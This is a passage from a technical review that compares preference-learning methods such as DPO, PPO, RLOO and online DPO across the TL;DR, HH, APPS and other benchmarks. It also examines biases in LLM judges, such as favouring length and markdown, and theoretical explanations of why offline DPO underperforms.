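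Under these assumptions, no method should score above 70%, even if people preferred its answer every time. Yet GRPO, which trains on several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average, scored 75% on TL;DR with the larger judge, which implies a true win rate of 112.5%. Chance could explain this only if GRPO's true win rate was close to 100%. The probability of scoring 75% or more on 200 prompts is about 7% if the true win rate is 100%, and less than 1% if it is 90%.

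More likely, the assumptions are wrong. The judge may be more accurate on these pairs than on the ones used to measure its accuracy, perhaps because GRPO's summaries are so clearly better than the SFT model's. Or its errors may favour some methods over others, which can change the ranking.

The two judges' scores also suggest that the errors lean in one direction. Of the 36 win rates in the paper, 35 are higher with the larger judge and the other is unchanged. Even DQN's win rate on TL;DR rises, from 32% to 35%. If errors were symmetric, switching to a more accurate judge would raise win rates above 50% and lower those below it. The larger judge seems to be biased toward trained models' answers over the SFT model's, or the smaller one biased against them.

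The choice between these judges hardly affects the ranking. Their orderings of the eighteen methods correlate at 0.98 on TL;DR and above 0.99 on HH. The disagreement between the tests therefore comes from the change of task and training, not from noise in one judge. It could still reflect a bias that both judges share, since both are Gemma models.

An invented example shows how a judge's errors can reverse a ranking. People prefer method A's answers to the baseline's 60% of the time and method B's 55% of the time. The judge is right about 70% of A's true wins and 70% of its true losses, so A scores 54%. Because the judge favours the style of B's answers, it counts 80% of B's true wins as wins, but also 45% of its true losses. B therefore scores $0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.45$, or about 64%, and leads by ten points despite being the worse method. The judge's overall accuracy is about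 70% on A and 69% on B, so its accuracy would not reveal the error in the ranking.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case that uses correct and incorrect exam answers instead of preferences. On mathematics questions, the true accuracies of two small models differed by only 0.3 points, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite direction. On biology questions, the same judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers, scoring 0.09, and moderately informative on Qwen's, scoring 0.38. This score is the share of correct answers the judge identified plus the share of incorrect answers it identified, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1.

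Researchers can correct for such errors if people label a sample of the comparisons. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the sample to estimate how often the judge is right about good and bad answers, then solves the equation above for the true rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that it is more precise to take the judge's win rate on the unlabelled prompts and subtract its average error on the labelled ones. But the sample has to cover each method being compared. Fiedler found that using one model's error rates to correct another's score can produce a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Spangher and colleagues give a single accuracy figure, not one for each algorithm, so readers cannot make the correction themselves.

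Newer judges still need this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of the comparisons in which the experts had a preference. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.38 to 0.51, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges' ranking also didn't carry over well to JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

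### Longer answers

Length bias is the best-studied judge error that can favour one algorithm over another. DPO models tend to write long answers, and early GPT-4 judges tended to rate longer answers higher. Rafailov and colleagues had already noticed this bias in the judges when they chose the wording of their judge's instructions.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on both HH and TL;DR, using Pythia-2.8B and the original DPO code. In the training data, preferred answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 80 tokens against 76 on HH and 38 against 35 on TL;DR. The DPO models produced answers about twice as long as either, and a weaker KL penalty made them longer still.

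To control this, the team subtracted a penalty $\alpha$ for every token from the reward and repeated the DPO derivation. The resulting loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. The last term attributes part of each preference to length. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the winner is 50 tokens longer, the bracket starts at 0.5 and the implied probability of the recorded choice is already 62% before any training. The policy has less left to learn from that pair. If the winner is the shorter answer, the policy has more to learn from it.

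The team had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the dataset's preferred answers. The length penalty made answers much shorter, while win rates rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, though neither change was statistically significant. If GPT-4 had been rewarding little besides length, halving the answers should have lowered win rates far more. Win rates differed more between models whose answers were equally long. Ordinary DPO can keep its answers short with a strong KL penalty, but this also stops it from learning much else. Models with a weak KL penalty and a length penalty wrote answers of the same length, and their win rates were nearly 20 points higher on HH and 15 points higher on TL;DR.

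Length may also explain why DPO's win rate on HH peaks so early in training. In the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), the DPO model's answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's, and its win rate peaked. After that, only length and KL divergence kept growing. The model with the length penalty improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, though its answers were not much more than half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. If they are right, an experiment that stops training at the peak would mostly measure what DPO learns first.

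It is less clear why DPO lengthens answers so much when its data barely favours length. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is $\beta h_\theta(y)$. Park and colleagues found little or no link between this reward and length on the dataset's answers, but on answers that the DPO models generated, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance. They interpret this as over-optimisation outside the training data. However, part of the link is arithmetic. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and on text that the policy generates, each token adds a positive amount on average. Longer answers would therefore get a higher implicit reward even if the policy had no special preference for length.

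Park and colleagues tested only one model size, but the problem also occurs in larger models. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that DPO made the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model 40% to 45% longer. DPO did not change the length of answers from a Meta model that had already been through preference learning, which suggests that the starting model matters as well as the algorithm.

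### Whether newer judges correct the bias

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether judges still favour long answers. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was practically zero (below 0.011) for all 21 judges. They warn against generalising from this because they used only one set of instructions and one measure of the bias.

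*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same judges differently. Soumik had a model pad 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair of original and padded answers a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded answer minus the share in which it chose the original. Soumik also compared answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, a markup for headings and bullet points.

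| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | -0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | -0.12 | +0.68 |

The results for Llama and the two Gemini models are hard to reconcile unless the two methods measure different things. In ordinary pairs of answers, length is mixed up with quality, and a preference for padding can be offset by something else. Soumik's pairs hold the content fixed, which makes them the better test of bias, although there are only 50 pairs and a single model wrote all the padding. The judges still took some account of quality. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges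 chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

People also like longer answers, sometimes for good reasons, so it is most useful to compare judges with people on the same pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, does this. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured them 9.9 points more, while two smaller models favoured them about 2 points less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

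Reward models matter here too, because they judged the eighteen algorithms. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct answer that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. The oldest model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Replacing an older judge with a newer one can therefore put algorithms that produce long answers at a disadvantage where they previously had an advantage.

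Formatting may be a bigger problem than length on harder tests. Four of Soumik's five judges chose markdown in 73% to 97% of 30 sampled pairs, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Reddit summaries of a few dozen tokens have little room for headings and bullet points, but long answers to open-ended questions often have many. A judge that seems fair on TL;DR can therefore still favour whichever algorithm produces the most heavily formatted answers on other tests.

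## Did the finding that DPO beats PPO survive?

The best-known result from the three tests is that DPO does at least as well as PPO. But Rafailov and colleagues' PPO runs were weak, either because PPO is hard to optimise or because the runs were badly set up. Other teams have since rerun PPO on the same data and compared the two methods on harder tasks.

### Repeats on the same tests

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* repeated OpenAI's work on TL;DR using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training each size with four random seeds. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own almost 80% of the time. The 2023 PPO model, which was about the same size, had won 57% of the time. Some of this difference may come from using a different judge, especially because the win rate rose with summary length. But PPO also beat SFT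 when the summaries were equally long, which the 2023 human study had not established for its own PPO model.

The team list more than twenty implementation details, some of which can spoil a training run. One is how the code handles the end of a summary. A model ends its text with a special marker, and training code adds filler to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Programmers often use the end marker as the filler too. Because supervised training ignores filler, the model then doesn't learn to stop. This also harms PPO, because the reward model learns to score a summary only at its end marker. The team kept the two markers separate and gave any summary without an end marker a fixed reward of -1.

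They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO's update depends on the ratio $\rho$ between a token's new and old probabilities, and dropout moves this ratio away from 1 before the weights have changed. They started the value model as a copy of the reward model, which improves the early updates. They report a separate effect on win rates only for reward whitening, an optional step that rescales rewards by their standard deviation. Whitening made summaries shorter and lowered win rates, but it made little difference at equal length. Two researchers could therefore get different scores for PPO on TL;DR because only one of them whitened rewards and the judge preferred longer summaries.

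Even with these details right, two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed. They reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and scored higher than the other runs on PPO's objective, including the KL penalty. Yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the posters' own less than 20% of the time, and one model had learned to omit the spaces between words. Anyone who trained a single small model with an unlucky seed would have concluded that PPO does not work on TL;DR.

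The paper gives no win rates for DPO. The team trained DPO models only to check how well the implicit reward predicted people's choices. That reward was less accurate than an ordinary reward model at all three sizes.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO and PPO directly on TL;DR and HH. GPT-4 judged answers to 1,000 test prompts against the reference summaries on TL;DR and the preferred replies on HH.

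| Win rate | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

DPO tied with PPO on TL;DR and beat it by 10 and 30 points on HH. On their own, these results would strengthen the 2023 claim that DPO beats PPO, but RLOO, another online reinforcement-learning method, did at least as well as DPO in every column of the table. RLOO learned from the same reward models as PPO, so a bad reward model can't fully explain PPO's low scores.

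RLOO stands for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". The policy writes $k$ answers to each prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best one has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4. RLOO needs no value model and treats the whole answer as one decision, while PPO treats each token as one.

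Ahmadian and colleagues also tested which parts of PPO helped. PPO can estimate an advantage mostly from the reward for the finished answer, or it can rely more on the value model's predictions along the way, which makes the estimates less noisy but biased. The more it relied on those predictions, the less reward the policy reached. PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did no harm. The researchers' explanation is that PPO's designers built these safeguards for networks that start from random weights and change sharply during training, whereas a language model that has already been through supervised training changes slowly and has little need for them.

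PPO's replies on HH with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 104.4 for DPO and about 60 for RLOO. A judge that favours length would widen DPO's lead, but the PPO model probably did learn something wrong, because a dozen words is too short for most answers to open-ended questions.

### What programming problems revealed

PPO did much better in a second study that used the same dialogue data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on HH and had GPT-4 compare its replies with the dataset's preferred ones. PPO won 57% of these comparisons and tied 21%, whereas its win rate in Ahmadian and colleagues' earlier study was 32%. DPO won 55% and tied 21%, not far from the 61.9% it won in the earlier study. The base models differ slightly, but the two studies disagree mostly about PPO. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues set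 PPO to rely as little as possible on the value model's intermediate estimates, the setting that had earned the most reward in the earlier experiments.

When GPT-4 compared the two algorithms' replies to 100 queries, PPO won 42, tied 28 and lost 30. This is weak evidence, because two equally good methods would split the 72 decided comparisons at least this unevenly about one time in five. A separate reward model that the team had not used in training also scored PPO higher, at 0.718 against 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 for the SFT model.

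The case against DPO rests much more on programming. Xu and colleagues used two collections of competition problems, APPS and CodeContests, which include test cases that a computer can use to check whether a program is correct. They rewarded programs that passed the tests and used no human preferences, so these experiments compare DPO and PPO when the feedback is nearly perfect. This probably helps PPO, because it can't easily over-optimise a reward that is almost always right.

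The team first improved PPO in three steps:

- They rescaled the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
- They raised the batch size from 64 answers to 512.
- They replaced the frozen reference model with a slow-moving average of the policy's own weights, so that the KL penalty no longer tied the policy so tightly to the SFT model.

On APPS, the score is the share of problems that a model solves with at least one of five programs.

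| | HH reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On HH, plain PPO produced about 94% of the improvement that PPO achieved with all three changes, so a researcher who tested only on HH would have had little reason to look for them. On introductory APPS problems, plain PPO lowered the model's score by about 21 points, and adding the three changes then raised it by 26 points.

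The ranking of untuned PPO and iterated DPO also reverses between tasks. In iterated DPO, the policy writes new answers, a grader labels them, and DPO trains on the result. Plain PPO scored higher on HH (0.706 against 0.678), but iterated DPO scored higher on introductory APPS problems (34.2% against 18.0%). However, the HH results come from a 7-billion-parameter model and the APPS results from Code Llama 34B, so model size as well as task could contribute to the reversal. At 13 billion parameters, larger batches also improved APPS results at every level of difficulty.

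The team then compared the tuned PPO with iterated DPO at three model sizes. Each cell gives the scores for introductory, interview and competition problems.

| APPS | 7B | 13B | 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8% | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6% | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9% |
| Iterated DPO | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3% | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8% | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7% |
| PPO | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4% | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6% | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1% |

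PPO beat iterated DPO at every size and level. But only PPO improved on supervised training at all, and only from 13 billion parameters up. A group limited to the 7-billion-parameter model would have found that neither method helped.

The gap was even wider on CodeContests. For each problem, a model writes 1,000 programs, which are filtered using the example tests in the problem description, and ten are then run on the hidden tests. With Code Llama 34B, SFT scored 15.2%, DPO 0.0%, iterated DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%. PPO's score beat the previous record of 16.4%, held by AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter system from DeepMind.

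A score of exactly zero looks more like a collapsed training run than a measure of what DPO can do. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. The team gave DPO only that one pass because it was making the model worse, and gave PPO sixteen. They varied DPO's batch size, and on APPS they also varied $\beta$ and found that it hardly mattered. But they list only one learning rate for DPO, so a lower one might have avoided the collapse.

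DPO also depended much more on its starting point. On APPS, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 12.8% of problems when training started from an SFT model, but 0.24% when it started from the model before supervised training. With PPO, the figures were 15.1% and 13.8%, respectively. Xu and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that DPO can raise the probability of answers that its data never covered. Iterated DPO failed to improve on SFT at any of three model sizes, which is better evidence than the zero score because it doesn't depend on one broken run.

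### How much the choice of algorithm matters

Programming is an extreme case, and most developers using preference learning want a better general assistant. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied that broader goal by changing one part of the training at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had already been through supervised training, and trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO on the same labelled data. They tested the results on eleven benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before preference training, the model's average score was 56.8.

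| Training data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant in a paired test. The gap was smallest on HH. The benchmarks and starting model were the same for every dataset, so someone who trained only on HH would have found the algorithms interchangeable, even with a much broader evaluation than the 2023 one. Some of the variation between datasets could be due to chance. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 2.3 points on school mathematics problems across five DPO runs with different random seeds, though an average over eleven benchmarks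 should vary less.

PPO's small average lead over DPO is the net of larger differences in both directions. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 higher on safety, but nearly all of that difference came from training on the Chatbot Arena data, which made both models less safe than the SFT model. The team noticed that PPO models were far more likely to work through reasoning and math problems step by step, which may explain some of the lead in reasoning.

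Data mattered more than the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on each of the datasets they had collected, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Replacing HH with UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a model that rates several qualities of each answer separately, raised DPO's average by 3.2 points, more than four times the average gain from replacing DPO with PPO.

Changing the reward model affected the PPO policy less than one might expect. Using a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion raised the policy's average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse, averaging 61.6.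 RewardBench is itself a substitute for a full training run that takes less compute, and in this case it ranked the two 13-billion-parameter reward models in the wrong order.

PPO can also train on prompts that have no labelled answers. Using prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. For general use, adding mathematics and coding prompts lowered the average score from 62.8 to 62.4. On a different base model, Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered it from 65.8 to 58.9. That drop of 6.9 points is larger than any difference between DPO and PPO in the study.

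PPO's lead over DPO did carry over to Llama 3. DPO averaged 64.1 there, and PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with the larger one. (A sentence in the paper has DPO ahead on Llama 3, but the table of results shows the opposite.)

### Offline DPO against online PPO

PPO's lead in these comparisons may not come from its loss. PPO is also online, meaning that it trains on answers the model generates during training, whereas ordinary DPO is offline and trains on a fixed dataset. If the new answers explain the lead, a developer could get the same benefit by training DPO on new answers too.

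Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an online version of DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step, the policy, PaLM 2-XS, wrote two answers to a prompt, the much larger PaLM 2-L picked the better one, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. PaLM 2-XS was the smallest of the three Google models in the study. Human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO 64% to 8% on TL;DR and 59% to 20% on the helpfulness part of HH, with ties making up the rest. In a four-way comparison on TL;DR, they chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, and reinforcement learning on a reward model built from human labels 6%.

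These margins are far too large to credit to fresh answers alone, because online DPO also had a better teacher. Offline DPO learned from the original human labels, and online DPO from the opinions of a large language model. Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with smaller annotators, using Gemini Pro as the judge:

| Annotator | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO | Against reinforcement learning from human labels |
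|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82% | 87% |

Fresh answers evidently do not guarantee improvement when the labels are poor. Online DPO lost to offline DPO when the annotator was no larger than the policy. Human raters found less of a difference, giving average quality scores of 3.41 to online DPO with the smallest annotator, 3.46 to offline DPO and 3.38 to reinforcement learning. On helpfulness, however, online DPO with the smallest annotator won 59% of comparisons with offline DPO, although the policy in that test was a larger model, PaLM 2-S.

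One of the paper's smaller experiments tests the DPO loss more fairly. The team gave online DPO the same reward model they had used for reinforcement learning from AI labels, and online DPO did better. Spangher and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their online DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline were within sampling error of each other on HH.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison a year later, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They kept the DPO loss and the source of feedback the same and varied only how often the model wrote new answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answers, and on real users' queries to ChatGPT, where a reward model scored the replies. They also ran GRPO, an online method.

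| | Before training | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 (checked answers) | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | 21.3 | 38.3 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| ArenaHard, GPT-4 as judge | 32.0 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| ArenaHard, GPT-4o as judge | 27.8 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 |

Training DPO online instead of offline raised its scores by 12 to 30 points on the two sets of user queries and by 5 points on mathematics. The two online methods differed by no more than 8 points, and which one scored higher on ArenaHard depended on the judge. Offline DPO scored well below the online methods even though conditions were more favorable to it here than on HH. It learned from answers that Llama itself had written before training began, whereas other models wrote the answers in HH.

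Fully online training may be unnecessary. When Lanchantin and colleagues updated the weights used to write new answers only once every 100 training steps, DPO scored 58.9 on Math500, about the same as when they updated them at every step. On user queries, updating every ten steps gave 81.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as judge. Updating less often is more efficient because many machines can write answers in parallel without waiting for the latest weights.

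So the objection is largely right about general assistants, but it explains less about programming. On APPS, Xu and colleagues' iterated DPO trained on programs that the base model had written, much as Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO trained on the base model's answers. The offline DPO improved mathematics by 6 points, but the iterated DPO made programming worse. Stale answers alone don't explain that decline, and neither study tried DPO with frequently refreshed answers on competition programming.

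### The version of the claim that stands

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) summarizes earlier comparisons as showing that PPO generally does better than DPO on preference tasks but needs the three additional techniques that Xu and colleagues used. This is a fair description of well-tuned PPO against offline DPO, although PPO's advantage on preference tasks is small and Ahmadian and colleagues found the reverse on HH. Theory doesn't settle which method is better either, since *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two approaches are equivalent only under certain conditions.

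The general claim that DPO is the better algorithm has not survived. On TL;DR and HH, the ranking depends on who implemented PPO, and other online methods match or beat DPO with the same data. None of these retests repeated the film-review experiment, where DPO's lead over PPO was clearest, so that result still stands for its own conditions, though doubts remain about how well the PPO runs were set up.

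The more modest claim that offline DPO improves on an SFT model with much less compute than PPO has held up well outside programming. The share of the available improvement it achieves varies. When Ivison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, DPO achieved about 60% to 80% of PPO's gain over the SFT model, depending on the base model and the reward model. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO achieved between a quarter and just over half of online DPO's gain. Offline DPO can still be a good choice for a team with a fixed set of preference pairs and a small budget.

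## Why can a method win on an easy test and lose on a harder one?

Offline DPO nearly matched PPO when both learned from HH data, but it scored zero on competition programming. DPO's loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives to the two answers in a pair, so it does not directly limit the probability of any other answer. This may partly explain the difference in results.

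### Answers that nobody compared

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers, and that the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. Nobody compared the third answer with anything. Here are two policies that training might produce:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | DPO loss ($\beta = 0.1$) | KL divergence |
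|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Policy B | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 1.86 |

Both policies make the first answer 90 times as likely as the second. The bracketed term in the DPO loss is therefore $0.1 \times \ln 90 = 0.45$ for both, and their losses are equal. But policy B gives the third answer 91% of the time, and the data contain no evidence on whether that answer is good.

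The KL divergence differs between the two policies because it is averaged over each policy's own answers. PPO estimates it on sampled answers, so a policy like B would keep producing the third answer and being penalised for it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.06 for A and 0.19 for B. This difference protects only against modest errors in the reward model. If the reward model scores the second answer 0.45 below the first, PPO's objective is still higher for B whenever the third answer scores more than about 0.15 above the first.

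DPO's loss permits policy B, but training may not produce it. If each answer had its own adjustable weight, the updates would raise the first answer's weight, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged. The probabilities would end near (0.97, 0.01, 0.02), with the same ratio of 90. But a language model uses the same weights for every answer, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of answers outside it.

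Xu and colleagues proved that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some policies that minimise the DPO loss. The first half follows from the algebra behind DPO, which converts an optimal policy back into a reward. If a reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, the reward recovered from its optimal policy fits them equally well.

Their counterexample for the second half uses a reference model that gives three answers probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), and one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. If the policy gives those two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. Any policy with $b = 0$ and $a > 0$ minimises it, including (0.1, 0, 0.9). PPO cannot reach that policy, because its exact solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, and the third one is zero.

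The theorem assumes exact minimisers, and the counterexample also needs a reference that gives the unseen answer zero probability. Neither condition holds in practice. Finite training never drives $b$ to zero, and a language model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability. The second condition is essential because, if the reference gave every answer some probability, any policy would be the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, and the two sets of solutions would coincide. The theorem therefore shows a way DPO can go wrong but does not establish how often it does.

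Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, objected that the counterexample also lets DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong. They assumed instead that this reward is nearly right, on average, for answers that the reference model writes. Even then, they proved, DPO's policy can end up infinitely far from a reference that leaves some answers out. A guarantee for DPO requires what they call global coverage:

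$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every answer } y$$

DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to $C$ times its root-mean-square reward error. Since a policy could put all its probability on one answer, $C$ has to be at least 1 divided by the reference's smallest probability, which is 10 in the example above. For a paragraph of text, $C$ is so large that the guarantee is useless. For online methods, the bound has to hold only for policies near the reference, because a reward model whose scores stay between $-R$ and $R$ keeps the KL divergence below $2R/\beta$.

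Song and colleagues concede that PPO would fail in the same way if the reward model could give an unseen answer an unlimited score. They rule this out because developers usually clip or normalise rewards. Even so, with $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the limit on KL divergence is 20, which allows a lot of drift. Reward models also have no extra information about answers that were never compared. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley-Terry training is guaranteed to recover preferences only for the pairs in the data. This applies to PPO's reward model as much as to DPO.

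### Signs of the problem in trained models

The problem also appears in small trained networks. Xu and colleagues built a toy task with eight prompts and eight answers, and left many pairs uncompared. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. With DPO, IPO or SLiC, both sequences became less likely during training, while some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

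Moving probability to unseen answers can also be right. Song and colleagues describe a model in which three answers lie on a line, with the second halfway between the others. If the second beats the first in the data, DPO makes both less likely and the third more likely, which is correct if quality keeps improving in that direction. DPO therefore depends on good generalisation, and an easy task is one where the model tends to generalise correctly to unseen answers.

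To test the coverage explanation on TL;DR, Song and colleagues changed DPO only by adding a KL penalty computed on answers that the policy samples during training. The resulting method, HyPO, needs no labels for those answers and no reward model. With Pythia-2.8B, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With the 1.4B model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, but this gain is less certain because results varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. HyPO still scored below another team's published PPO results for the same set-up, so the missing penalty explains some of DPO's deficit but probably not all of it.

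Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They started with a Llama 2 7B model given supervised training on unrelated instructions. After DPO, only 55.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. When they first trained the model on safe answers from SafeRLHF, so that its output resembled the comparison data, 71.8% of its answers were safe after DPO. Four rounds of DPO on freshly written answers raised the rate to 99.9%, but the helpfulness score stayed far below PPO's. The mismatch between the model and its data therefore accounts for most of the safety gap but little of the helpfulness gap.

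### Fixed data and fresh data

If missing coverage were the whole problem, a broad enough fixed dataset would solve it. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained both online and offline with the IPO loss on TL;DR, the helpful and harmless parts of HH, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models.

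An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human raters, relabelling every comparison and later judging the results. The offline policy learned directly from those labels, while the online policy learned from a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on the same labels, so neither had more information about the simulated raters. Online training still did better at the same KL divergence and reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, even though the offline runs covered many settings and the online runs used only one.

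They then saved all the pairs that the online policy had generated and labelled during training. An offline run on those pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When the team shuffled the pairs, the offline policy trained on the same data as the online policy, but on most of the datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Light shuffling did no harm. It seems to matter that each pair roughly resembles what the policy would write at that point in training, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' later results with less frequent updates.

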